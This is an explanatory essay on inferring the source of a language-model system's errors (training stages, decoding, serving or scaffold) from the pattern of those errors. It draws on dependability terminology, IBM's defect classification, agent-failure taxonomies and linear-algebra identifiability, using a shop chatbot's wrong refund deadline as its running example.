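# Diagnosing the source of a language model's failures from the pattern of its errors

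## How a language model is built and what it means to locate a fault

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Companies build chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service agents on such models, and all of these sometimes produce false or useless output. Fault diagnosis means finding where in the system, or at which stage of its making, a failure began. This matters because some repairs take far more time and computing power than others. Someone can rewrite a paragraph of instructions in minutes, whereas the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

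The pattern of a system's errors is one kind of evidence about their source. An engineer collects many wrong answers, sorts them into types and measures each type's share of the total. The method needs only the system's outputs, so even an outsider can try it. How much the pattern reveals depends on how the system works.

### From training text to an answer

Suppose an online shop allows refunds for 30 days. A customer asks the shop's assistant how long she has, and it gives a fluent, definite but wrong answer: "You can claim a refund up to 90 days after purchase."

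The model behind that sentence began with pretraining, in which developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text. At each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

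P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Each token depends on everything before it, so a wrong "90" early in a reply affects the rest. Pretraining on text produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information but is hard to use. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. Given the customer's question, it might continue with three more questions.

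Fine-tuning trains the base model on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good replies, so that it answers in the right form. The shop's examples might be transcripts from its support desk.

In reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. With human feedback, the scores come from a reward model, a separate network that developers train to predict how people rank alternative answers. For mathematics or code, a rule that checks the answer can provide the score instead. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the human comparisons.

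Diagnosis is complicated because a problem that appears during reinforcement learning can require a fix in the fine-tuning stage before it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, explains that this stage reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. The book gives the example of a model being trained to use a search tool. Before fine-tuning, the model's queries were malformed, every attempt failed the format check in the same way, and the reward stayed flat. After fine-tuning, the reward began to change, though nobody had changed how it worked.

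The remaining parts act each time someone asks a question. Serving is the hardware and software that run the model. It routes each request to a copy of the model and passes on the probabilities that the model computes. Decoding uses those probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and repeats. An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that always picking the most probable token tends to make longer replies repetitive. Many systems therefore draw at random from among the likely tokens.

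The scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that connect the model to the world. It takes in the customer's question, adds the shop's written instructions and perhaps a page from the shop's files, and sends it all to the model. Then it shows the reply to the customer or uses it to run a tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Companies often build their customer-service chatbots on another company's model, so the shop in the example may control only the scaffold.

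### Five routes to one wrong sentence

Each of the five sources could have produced the 90-day answer alone.

Pretraining could have caused the error if the shop's policy appeared on one page of the training text or none, while thousands of pages were about 90-day refunds. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that facts without repeated support in the training text lead to errors even when that text contains no mistakes. Recurring patterns such as grammar do not have this problem. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), gives an example: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a base model to state false birthdays in at least 20% of cases.

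The error could come from the support transcripts used in fine-tuning. If the shop recorded them two years ago, under a more generous policy, the model has learned the old deadline from conversations that were accurate at the time.

The reward model could have given higher scores to definite replies. If the people who ranked the answers preferred "90 days" to "I don't have that information" without checking the policy, reinforcement learning would have made the language model state deadlines confidently more often, whether or not they were correct.

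Decoding can cause the error even if the weights have no defect. If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "30" and 0.2 to "90", a decoder that samples in proportion to those probabilities will print "90" for about one customer in five. Serving could have the same effect by routing some requests to an outdated copy of the model.

The scaffold, finally, could have fetched an archived policy page. The model then repeats accurately what the page says.

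A customer sees the same words whatever fault produced them. In November 2022, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the airline's website excluded requests made after travel. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay Moffatt $812.02. The airline had disclosed nothing about the kind of chatbot it was running, which may not have used a language model. The tribunal could decide who had to pay without anyone finding out what had gone wrong inside the chatbot.

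### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study the dependability of computer systems distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", so somebody has to judge what the fault is.

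In the scaffold version of the refund story, the fault is an archived page that someone left in the search index, and the error is the text in the model's context that presents 90 days as current policy. In the fine-tuning version, the fault is a batch of old transcripts, and the error is a set of weights that puts most of the probability on "90". The failure in both versions is the sentence on the customer's screen.

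A fault can have no effect until some input activates it. The archived page, for example, causes no error until a customer asks about refunds. An error can also disappear before anyone notices it, because a later step overwrites it or never uses it. The recorded failures therefore reflect only some of the faults present, and which ones they reflect depends partly on what customers ask.

The labels also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. When one component delivers a wrong result to another, the first component's failure becomes a fault for the second. For the team that maintains the shop's search tool, returning the archived page is a failure with its own earlier cause. If the shop's management had written "90 days" into the specification by mistake, every part would have worked as specified and the customer would still have received a wrong answer. Avižienis and colleagues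 allow for this case, and concede that failures can be subjective and open to dispute.

Language-model researchers mostly use "error" to mean a wrong output, which a dependability engineer would call a failure. The terms "error type" and "error profile" follow the researchers' usage. A model's internal state usually can't be observed directly, and learning about it can take extra questions. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model that answers wrongly lacks a fact or has the fact and fails to use it. They wrote 2,925 questions that each describe one of two similar scientists and include a fact that rules out one of them. Across eight model configurations, the rate of wrong choices ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately. In many cases where a model had chosen wrongly,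 it got those facts right in isolation, which the wrong choices alone could not have shown. Hu and colleagues attribute the wrong choices to associations that are frequent in the pretraining text, but that explanation rests on a theoretical model with strong assumptions, whereas the separate questions provide direct evidence about behaviour.

### Three meanings of "source"

Even with every record open, two competent engineers could name different sources for the 90-day answer, because they may be looking for different things.

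One investigator may want to find the earliest departure from correct behaviour. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a method for diagnosing agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. It labels the steps of a trajectory, the full record of an agent's work on one task, by their role in an error. The step that first introduces the error is its origin, steps that inherit the error and pass it on are propagation, and the step where the user can see it is the manifestation.

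The other engineer may want the part whose correction would have prevented the failure. Identifying it requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to training in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*. They define the effect of a stage as the model's score on some behaviour minus the score it would have had without that stage's updates. They checked their estimates by retraining models with the stage left out. This is an intervention in the strict sense, because it changes one part and holds the rest fixed to see what happens. Their bound on the estimation error grows exponentially with the number of training steps after the stage, so it is largest for pretraining, which has the most training after it.

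Someone who has to fix the assistant quickly probably wants to find the place where a repair takes the least work. Jiang and colleagues use a similar criterion in the last step of their method, where a language model proposes hypothetical repairs and rates each one on whether it would resolve the complaint and how little of the trajectory it changes.

In the refund example, the earliest departure, the preventive correction and the easiest repair can each fall at a different stage. Suppose pretraining left the model with a strong association between this shop and 90 days, and fine-tuning on the old support transcripts then reinforced it. The earliest departure is in pretraining, but correcting the pretraining text would not have prevented the error, because the transcripts would still have taught the model the wrong deadline. Fine-tuning on transcripts that said "30 days" would have overridden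 the earlier association, so the preventive correction is in fine-tuning. The easiest repair is probably to add the current policy to the scaffold's instructions, even though the scaffold had no defect.

Which stage is at fault also depends on what "correcting" a stage means. Zhang and colleagues' definition requires skipping fine-tuning altogether. The model then falls back on the 90-day deadline from pretraining, so by this test fine-tuning had almost no effect on the deadline. If correcting fine-tuning instead means replacing the transcripts with accurate ones, fine-tuning becomes the decisive stage.

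Research on agents often combines these three meanings. *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure, and recommends it as the most actionable point for repair. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) accepts that a failed run may contain several decisive errors and takes the earliest as the root cause. *HPFA* (2026) also chooses the earliest and treats later repairable steps as its consequences, but calls this rule a convention. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), however, an error runs from step 12 to step 16 to step 19, and the method attributes the failure to step 16, which matches the benchmark's label. A rule that always chose the start of the chain would have chosen step 12, so two diagnostic methods can disagree without either being wrong about what happened in the run.

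### When two parts are to blame

A failure can also have more than one source. Suppose the assistant got the shop's deadline wrong because pretraining never supplied it and the reward model scored definite answers above admissions of ignorance. The assistant would have given the correct deadline if it had been in the training text, and would have said it did not have the information if the reward had been different. Fixing either defect would have prevented the failure.

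Kalai and colleagues show mathematically why a base model trained to imitate text will make some errors, though they note that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make none. They argue that confident falsehoods survive later training because tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank, so guessing scores better than leaving a blank. This argument about incentives is less secure than the theorem. CSET's explainer describes a case from April 2026 in which the compounding effects of two later training processes led GPT models to mention goblins strangely often.

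The source of an error is harder to locate when either of two faults could produce it alone. Suppose the old transcripts and the archived page are both present, and each is enough to produce the wrong answer, "90 days". An engineer who replaces only the transcripts still gets that answer, and so does one who deletes only the page. Changing one part at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither is at fault. Such combinations may not be rare. Avižienis and colleagues observe that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to come from several coexisting faults.

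### Error profiles and signatures

A single wrong sentence has too many possible explanations to reveal its source, but the pattern across a thousand wrong answers may narrow them down. A system's error profile is the share of its errors that falls into each error type. A source's signature is the error profile it would produce if it were the only source at fault.

In the shop's case, each cause might produce a different pattern of errors. Random sampling would produce deadlines that change when the customer asks again, such as 90 days and then 30 a minute later. An archived refund page would produce the same wrong number every time, alongside correct answers about delivery and warranties. A reward model that scores definite answers higher would produce invented details on every subject where the shop's policy is obscure. An engineer who saw one of these patterns would have a sensible first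 guess about the cause.

Old transcripts and an entire archive of old policy pages both produce out-of-date answers, consistently, on every subject where the policy has changed. If the error types record only the content of the answers, the two sources have the same signature, and collecting more complaints won't distinguish them. Deleting the archive and asking again might distinguish them in an afternoon, but an outside auditor who can only send questions has no access to the archive. When several sources are active at once, the error profile is a blend of their signatures, and whether those signatures can be separated is a question of algebra.

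Avižienis and colleagues wrote that independent faults usually cause distinct errors but can happen to cause similar ones. They were describing engineered systems whose components an engineer can inspect separately. Failures from all five sources in a language model reach the user through the same stream of text, so it is unclear how often independent faults cause distinct errors there. It is also unclear when an error profile is enough to identify one source, and when someone has to change a part and check the errors again.

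## Sorting errors by symptom and by cause

An error profile depends on the categories chosen before counting. If the shop in the refund example sorts its assistant's wrong answers by topic, it learns what customers ask about, but if it sorts them by the repair each one needed, it learns which parts of the system keep going wrong. A label can describe a symptom visible in the output, such as "out-of-date answer", or a cause, such as "archived page in the search index". Most taxonomies of language-model errors use symptoms. An older scheme for ordinary software came much closer to using causes, and engineers used it to find weak stages in their own work.

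### How IBM diagnosed projects from their defects

*Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) describes how to judge how well a software project is going from the kinds of defect its programmers fix. Statistical models of the time treated all defects as alike, so they could be used to forecast reliability but not to decide what to change. Causal analysis was a better guide to that, but people had to study the defects one at a time. Under the IBM scheme, the programmer who corrects a defect picks one of eight types, according to what the correction changed. Each type has an expected place in the development process.

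| Defect type | What the correction changes | Expected place in the process |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability, an interface to users or other products, or a global data structure; needs a formal design change | Points to high-level design, whenever testers find it |
| Timing/serialisation | The management of shared or real-time resources | Points to low-level design; more common at system test |
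| Algorithm | A procedure or local data structure, without a design change | Share rises as reviewers reach low-level design |
| Interface | Communication with other components, modules or device drivers | Share falls as the design becomes detailed; can peak at integration test |
| Checking | The validation of data before the program uses it | Share rises in code inspection |
| Assignment | A few lines of code, such as a starting value | Code inspection or unit test should catch it |
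| Build/package/merge | Mistakes in code libraries, change management or version control | Library and version control |
| Documentation | Publications and maintenance notes | Writing of those documents |

The expected profile therefore shifts as a product moves through development. Function defects should shrink as a share of the total, and very few should remain at system test, which covers the whole product. Assignment defects can peak at unit test, which covers single pieces of code, and interface defects can peak at integration test, which covers the pieces joined together. If the profile at system test looks like the one expected at unit test, the product has reached system test too early.

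The order of the departures also matters. Suppose function defects are unusually common in the high-level design inspection, unusually rare in the function test and common again in the system test. Chillarege and colleagues infer from this that the design is still faulty and that the function test probably failed to expose the faults, so the team should overhaul that test.

They state two conditions for such inferences. The necessary condition is that defects can be classified by meaning, into classes that relate to the process and can explain the product's progress through it. The sufficient condition is that the classes form a "spanning set" over the process, meaning that together they cover every part of it about which someone wants to draw conclusions. The classes should also be orthogonal, so that each defect fits only one. Nobody can guarantee coverage in advance. The first pilot used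 five types, and the researchers added a timing type only after they moved on to software that did several things at once.

One pilot project examined a component that IBM already knew had been difficult to develop. The researchers divided its history into four periods, the last three about six months long, and classified a sample of defects from each. In the final period, which roughly corresponded to the system test, the number of defects almost doubled and function defects rose to almost half the total. The researchers concluded that the team should have reviewed the design again instead of testing harder.

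The pilot is good evidence that the profile would have signaled a problem, but weaker evidence that the design stage was at fault, because the researchers knew about the trouble before they looked and nobody reran the project with a better design review. A rising share of function defects can also be harmless. In *Process Metamorphosis in IBM SSD-SSD*, an account of introducing the scheme in IBM's storage division, Messmore warns that a team may have planned to add new functions throughout development. Late function defects would then be normal, and an analyst could only tell by checking the project's plan.

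Sometimes the error profile narrows the possible causes without identifying a single one. Chillarege and Prasad (2002), in *Test and Development Process Retrospective*, studied about 1,000 defects in a business application whose testing had dragged on. They sorted the defects by trigger, the condition that brings a defect to light. Roughly 60% had the simplest trigger, straightforward use of a single function. Earlier checks should have caught such defects, so the researchers inferred a "weakness in code inspection and/or unit test". A weakness in either stage could have produced the same profile.

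A profile of errors can show that a confident guess is wrong. Engineers commonly believed that timing was the main trigger for a class of memory-corruption defects in IBM's MVS operating system. According to Chillarege and colleagues, timing triggered only 12.4% of them, and the most common trigger was conditions at the limits of a program's permitted range. Inspecting the code for those conditions would therefore find more of the defects than testing on many hardware configurations.

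### Why the person who makes the repair chooses the label

Chillarege and colleagues rejected the simplest scheme, which was to ask programmers where each defect entered the product. They considered this an opinion survey. Programmers know what they have just changed, but they would have to guess about stages they may never have seen.

In IBM's storage division, as Messmore describes, the tester who opened a defect record entered the trigger and the likely effect on customers. The person who supplied the fix entered the defect type when closing the record. By then somebody had found and changed the faulty code, so engineers already knew the immediate cause of each defect. They used the distribution of types only to infer which stage of development had let so many defects of a given type through.

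A repair tells us less about the cause of an error in a language-model system than in ordinary software. Programmers usually fix code where it is wrong, but the easiest way to fix the shop's assistant may be to change a scaffold that had no defect. A label based on that repair would identify the wrong part as the cause, so anyone copying IBM's scheme would need a rule about which repairs can be used to assign labels.

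### Where the AI categories came from

Researchers usually classify language-model errors from an output or a transcript, before anyone has repaired anything. They arrive at their categories in different ways, as three taxonomies show.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several language-model agents take on roles and exchange messages in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They used grounded theory, which means they built categories from the material instead of starting with a list. From 150 trajectories they derived MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups. The groups are system design issues, such as disobeying the task specification; inter-agent misalignment, such as ignoring another agent's input; and task verification, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

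*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents' errors into more than 20 categories in three areas: reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. The taxonomy is based largely on earlier research on how agents fail. Annotators applied it to 148 trajectories of agents searching the web or repairing software, and marked 841 errors.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches for ordinary chatbot answers. In *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers*, they analysed failed conversations from online users and merged the results with published classifications. Their "misattribution framework" has six main categories: instruction following, response quality, knowledge ability, reasoning capability, safety and other errors. These divide into 15 subcategories, such as truncation, refusal to answer and hallucination. They applied the framework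 to 21,702 answers, mostly in Chinese, from the chatbots ERNIE Bot and Hunyuan. Of these, 8,026 contained an error.

### How well people and classifiers agree

If two annotators would sort the same errors differently, their profiles differ even though the system has not changed. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

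κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two people agree on 90% of errors and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Human annotators agree closely when they apply these taxonomies. Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for MAST. Xu and colleagues had three people label every answer and a senior expert settle disagreements. Agreement on error types was 0.832, measured with a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Four annotators with software engineering experience labelled TRAIL, and Deshpande and colleagues describe agreement on a separate set of 63 trajectories as high.

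Reading transcripts is slow (30 to 40 minutes for each TRAIL trajectory), so researchers would like a model to do it. On MAST, a language model judge matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is the better measure because a judge can get high accuracy just by answering "absent" for rare failure modes. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model that chose the right category for 83.6% of answers, compared with 72.4% for GPT-4. Their model was much better at detecting errors than at naming their type.

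TRAIL proved far harder for the models of early 2025. F1, the usual score for this task, combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true errors it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on the web-search trajectories with 0.389, and Gemini 2.5 Flash led on the software ones with 0.213. Nearly every model scored zero on "context handling failures", in which an agent loses track of information or instructions it already has. Scores were lower when a model also had to locate the error. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) calls labelling and locating errors together the strictest of its measures on the same benchmark.

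None of these figures measures whether people know the source of an error. Three people who have never seen the shop's files can all agree that "90 days" is out of date.

### Causal names, symptom definitions

In the misattribution framework, an error's label depends partly on the kind of question, although the category names "knowledge ability" and "reasoning capability" sound like parts of a model that could be defective. Annotators assign "incorrect answers", a knowledge category, when a reply to an objective question is wrong. They assign "result error", a reasoning category, when the final outcome of reasoning is wrong, particularly in mathematics or coding.

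Xu and colleagues illustrate the reasoning categories with the chance of picking the letter "n" from the word "polynomial", which is 1/10. An answer that counts two n's and gives 1/5 has a "process error". An answer that correctly counts one n but still gives 1/5 has a "result error". The distinction helps someone reading the answers, but either mistake could have come from pretraining, fine-tuning or an unlucky sample during decoding.

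The overall profile has the same limitation. Reasoning errors made up 60% of the total and knowledge errors 24%, but more than half of the questions were about reasoning or mathematics. Xu and colleagues want to use error labels to guide improvements to pretraining and later training, but none of their 15 categories corresponds to a training stage, and the profile alone doesn't show which stage to improve.

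MAST describes behaviour too. An agent may disobey the task specification because the specification is vague, which is a fault in the scaffold, or because fine-tuning left the model poor at following instructions. Cemri and colleagues caution that similar symptoms can have different root causes. When information goes missing, for instance, one agent may have withheld it or another may have ignored it. They also changed how some of the systems worked and counted the failure modes again, which gives better evidence about the scaffold than the original counts could.

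A failure mode found in a failed run may not have caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful runs using the MAST categories. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, "incorrect verification", in which an agent approves a faulty result, appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. With Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%. The behaviour is clearly associated with failure, but many runs succeed despite it. The cause may also lie much earlier in the record. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50.

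TRAIL mixes symptoms with something closer to causes. Its system-execution categories include wrong tool definitions, missing access keys and refusals from an outside service that has received too many requests. The software often reports these with a standard error code, so annotators have little to guess. But the code may identify only the immediate cause. For example, a service may refuse requests because its limit is too low or because the agent keeps repeating the same call.

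Such errors were rare in TRAIL. Nearly 42% of the total were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. Part of this profile reflects the prompts, because Deshpande and colleagues deliberately added instructions to the software tasks, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors. It is therefore doubtful that the high share is a sign, as they take it to be, that current systems struggle with high-level reasoning and understanding a task.

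The two halves of TRAIL also differ in model, scaffold and task. The web-search trajectories came from OpenAI's o3-mini in a system with a manager agent and a search agent, while the software trajectories came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as a single agent. Any of these differences could explain a difference between the two error profiles. To separate their effects, each model would have to run in each scaffold on the same tasks.

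### Ten errors sorted twice

Suppose the shop collects ten complaints about its assistant. A clerk sorts them by symptom. Engineers then correct one part of the system at a time and ask each question again until they find the correction that removes the error.

| Wrong output | Symptom | Source, found by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 90 days for refunds instead of 30 | Out of date | Scaffold: archived page |
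| Quotes last year's delivery charge | Out of date | Scaffold: archived page |
| Gives the old warranty period | Out of date | Fine-tuning: old transcripts |
| Gives a former address for returns | Out of date | Fine-tuning: old transcripts |
| Invents a loyalty discount | Invented | Reward model: preferred definite answers |
| Invents the founder's birthday | Invented | Pretraining: fact too rare in the text |
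| Offers a jacket in a colour that does not exist | Invented | Decoding: drew an unlikely token |
| Stops in mid-sentence | Incomplete | Serving: limit on reply length |
| Answers one of two questions | Incomplete | Scaffold: cut off the customer's message |
| Leaves out the steps for a return | Incomplete | Fine-tuning: examples too short |

Of the clerk's wrong answers, 40% are out of date, 30% are invented and 30% are incomplete. The shop can use this profile to warn customers about old information, or to check whether next month's version makes fewer mistakes of each kind. But the shop can't tell from the profile who should fix the mistakes. If a manager guessed that the out-of-date answers came from the archive and deleted it, that would fix only two of the four.

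The engineers traced 30% of the errors to the scaffold, 30% to fine-tuning, 20% to decoding and serving, 10% to pretraining and 10% to the reward model. The shop can use this profile to decide where to spend its money. But the profile could not have helped the engineers diagnose these ten errors, because they had to find the source of each one before they could count it. It could help with the next batch of complaints. If the engineers know how often each source produced each symptom, they may be able to infer sources from symptoms without repairing everything again.

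### What a profile needs before it counts as evidence

That inference requires mutually exclusive categories, but MAST's categories overlap. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used a judge model to apply MAST to conversations from before and after a new kind of training. Before the training, 67.8% of conversations had a coordination failure and 58.8% had a failure of verification or termination. These figures add up to more than 100% because one conversation can receive several labels, so they are valid as rates but not as shares of a whole. Cemri and colleagues also found that some failure modes tend to occur together, with correlations of up to 0.63, so two high rates may partly count the same evidence twice.

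Xu and colleagues avoid the overlap by allowing only the most relevant label for each answer. They acknowledge that their method therefore misses errors that occur together. TRAIL labels each error separately, so it misses fewer of them.

The categories must also cover the errors that occur. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared three failures by groups of forecasting agents with the categories in MAST. Two fitted clearly, but no single category cleanly matched the third, in which the agents had settled on a midpoint for the sake of consensus. If annotators force such cases into the nearest category, they inflate its count with errors of another kind.

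Unreliable labels distort an error profile, and collecting more data doesn't correct the distortion. Suppose 80% of a system's errors are out of date and 20% are invented, and a classifier labels each kind correctly 84% of the time. It will report 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 70.4% as out of date and 29.6% as invented. This overstates the invented share by almost half, and labeling more errors would only make the wrong figure more precise. An engineer who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them, provided the rates stay the same on the new system. Changing the judge model can change the rates. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that judges with identical inputs and definitions may still disagree about the details of why a run failed.

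The hardest requirement to meet is knowing which source produces each type of error. IBM's engineers had a theory of which stage produced which defects, but still had to calibrate the expected profile for each development process. MAST, TRAIL and the misattribution framework provide no comparable link between error types and the five sources in a language-model system. Someone would have to establish that link using systems with known faults, which researchers either planted or engineers identified by finding the corrections that removed them.

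Even if we know how causes are linked to symptoms, we can't use that link to distinguish two sources with the same signature. In the shop's table, the scaffold and fine-tuning each produced two out-of-date answers and one incomplete one. The clerk might be able to tell them apart with better categories, for example by splitting the out-of-date answers according to whether the wrong fact appears in the pages the scaffold fetched. The refund deadline and delivery charge would then go into one category and the warranty period and returns address into the other, so the signatures would differ. To do this, the clerk would need the scaffold's logs as well as the customers' complaints.

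## When an error profile determines its source

Once someone has measured each source's signature, working out the sources' shares from an error profile is a problem in linear algebra. Write the observed profile as a list of numbers q, one for each error type, and the unknown shares of the sources as a list w. Put the signatures side by side as the columns of a table S. If every error has exactly one source, then

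q = S w

The predicted frequency of an error type is the average of how often each source produces it, weighted by each source's share of the errors.

Public health researchers use this model to estimate what people die of in places where doctors certify few deaths. Interviewers ask relatives about the symptoms before each death. The signatures come from a nearby hospital, where staff have recorded both symptoms and causes. King and Lu (2008), in *Verbal Autopsy Methods with Multiple Causes of Death*, showed how to solve for the shares without diagnosing individual deaths. They tested the method on 2,822 deaths in urban Chinese hospitals, with 13 causes and 56 symptoms. They used signatures from three cities to estimate the shares in three others, withholding the causes recorded there, and the estimates were close to the recorded shares. In Tanzania, signatures from 1,261 hospital deaths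 worked about as well for 282 deaths in the general population. So a profile can be enough if someone has already established the causes of many similar cases.

### Three sources, then four

The equation has only one solution, whatever the profile, exactly when the columns of S are linearly independent, meaning that no signature can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of the others. *Estimation of quantum finite mixtures* (2009) traces this condition to work by Teicher more than four decades earlier. With K error types, at most K signatures can be independent, so a profile can separate at most K sources. Cancer geneticists use the same equation to infer what damaged a tumour's DNA. They sort mutations into 96 categories, so they can separate at most 96 processes, as *A comprehensive comparison of tools for fitting mutational signatures* (Medo, Ng and Medová, 2024) points out.

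Here is an invented example for a chat assistant with three possible sources of error.

| Error type | Pretraining | Reward model | Decoding | Observed profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated fact | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Garbled text | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

Garbled text makes up 80% of decoding errors and 10% of the errors from either other source. It makes up 17% of all errors, so decoding must account for a tenth of them, since 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17. Pretraining and the reward model account for the other 0.9. Fabricated facts make up 44% of all errors, so if pretraining's share is p, then 0.7p + 0.2(0.9 − p) + 0.01 = 0.44. The only solution is p = 0.5, which leaves 0.4 for the reward model.

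Now suppose fine-tuning is also a possible source, with the signature (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), exactly halfway between the signatures of pretraining and the reward model. Reassigning equal shares of the errors from those two sources to fine-tuning then leaves the profile unchanged.

| Fine-tuning | Pretraining | Reward model | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
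| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Fine-tuning may have caused none of the errors or four fifths of them, and observing a million more errors of the same three types would not settle which. Pretraining, fine-tuning and the reward model now form an ambiguity group, a set of possible sources that are indistinguishable given the available observations. Tests of ordinary programs also leave such groups.

The profile still rules a lot out. Decoding's share of the errors is 0.1 in every solution, and pretraining's share is always 0.1 larger than the reward model's. A diagnosis should report the range of possible values for each share. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) takes this approach to a related problem, estimating the mixture of text on which a developer trained a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer's rules show which pair of characters or word pieces was most frequent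 at each step of its training. Each rule excludes some mixtures, leaving a set of possible ones.

A few profiles have only one solution, even with four sources. If the observed profile were (0.64, 0.19, 0.17), the only explanation would be 90% pretraining and 10% decoding, because any share for fine-tuning would force the reward model's share below zero. The quantum mixtures paper notes this exception for profiles at the boundary of what the sources can produce.

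### One garbled answer

Knowing the shares does not reveal the source of any particular error. Suppose the assistant in the three-source example prints a line of garbled text. Such text is eight times likelier under decoding than under either other source, so an engineer might go straight to the decoder. But decoding faults are rare, and Bayes' rule takes this into account:

P(decoding | garbled) = (0.8 × 0.1) / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

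Pretraining produced 29% of the garbled answers and the reward model 24%, so an engineer who blamed the decoder for a garbled answer would be wrong slightly more often than right.

If a bad software update raised decoding's share to half of all errors, the same line of garbled text would come from decoding 89% of the time. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give a similar medical example. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic it becomes much stronger evidence, even though the disease still produces the same symptoms.

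It therefore helps to estimate each cause's share of cases before diagnosing individual ones. King and Lu simulated 3,000 cases with five possible causes, whose shares differed greatly from those in the classifier's training data. A standard classifier identified 40.5% of the causes correctly. A method that first estimated the new shares identified 59.8%, but still got about two in five wrong.

### Signatures that change, overlap or go missing

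All of this works only if a source produces the same mix of symptoms wherever it occurs. King and Lu's method fails, for instance, if hospitals keep patients with certain diseases alive long enough to develop symptoms that people who die at home never have.

The requirement looks harder to meet for language models, because their errors depend on the questions. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) compared training methods on questions about cause and effect. On tests similar to the training data, the main failures were not recognising the type of question and not identifying the variables to adjust for, both for models trained by supervised fine-tuning and for one trained by reinforcement learning. On more complex tests, the fine-tuned models' main failures fell into a category for unexpected behaviour, while the reinforcement-learning model's main failures stayed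 the same. These are profiles of whole models, not signatures of known faults, but they suggest that a signature measured on one set of questions may be wrong for another. They also give engineers a reason to vary the questions, since this difference in main failures appeared only on the harder tests.

Signatures can be linearly independent but still too similar to give a precise estimate of each source's share of the errors. Suppose two sources each cause half of a system's errors, and an engineer labels 1,000 errors. If fabricated facts make up 70% of one source's errors and 20% of the other's, the standard error of the estimated share is about 3 percentage points. If the figures are 50% and 45%, it is about 32 points, and reducing it to 3 would take about 100,000 labeled errors. Lipton and colleagues proved a general bound on the squared error of a method that uses a classifier's outputs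 as the symptoms. The bound grows as 1/σ², where σ measures how far the columns are from being linearly dependent, and the method is invalid when σ = 0.

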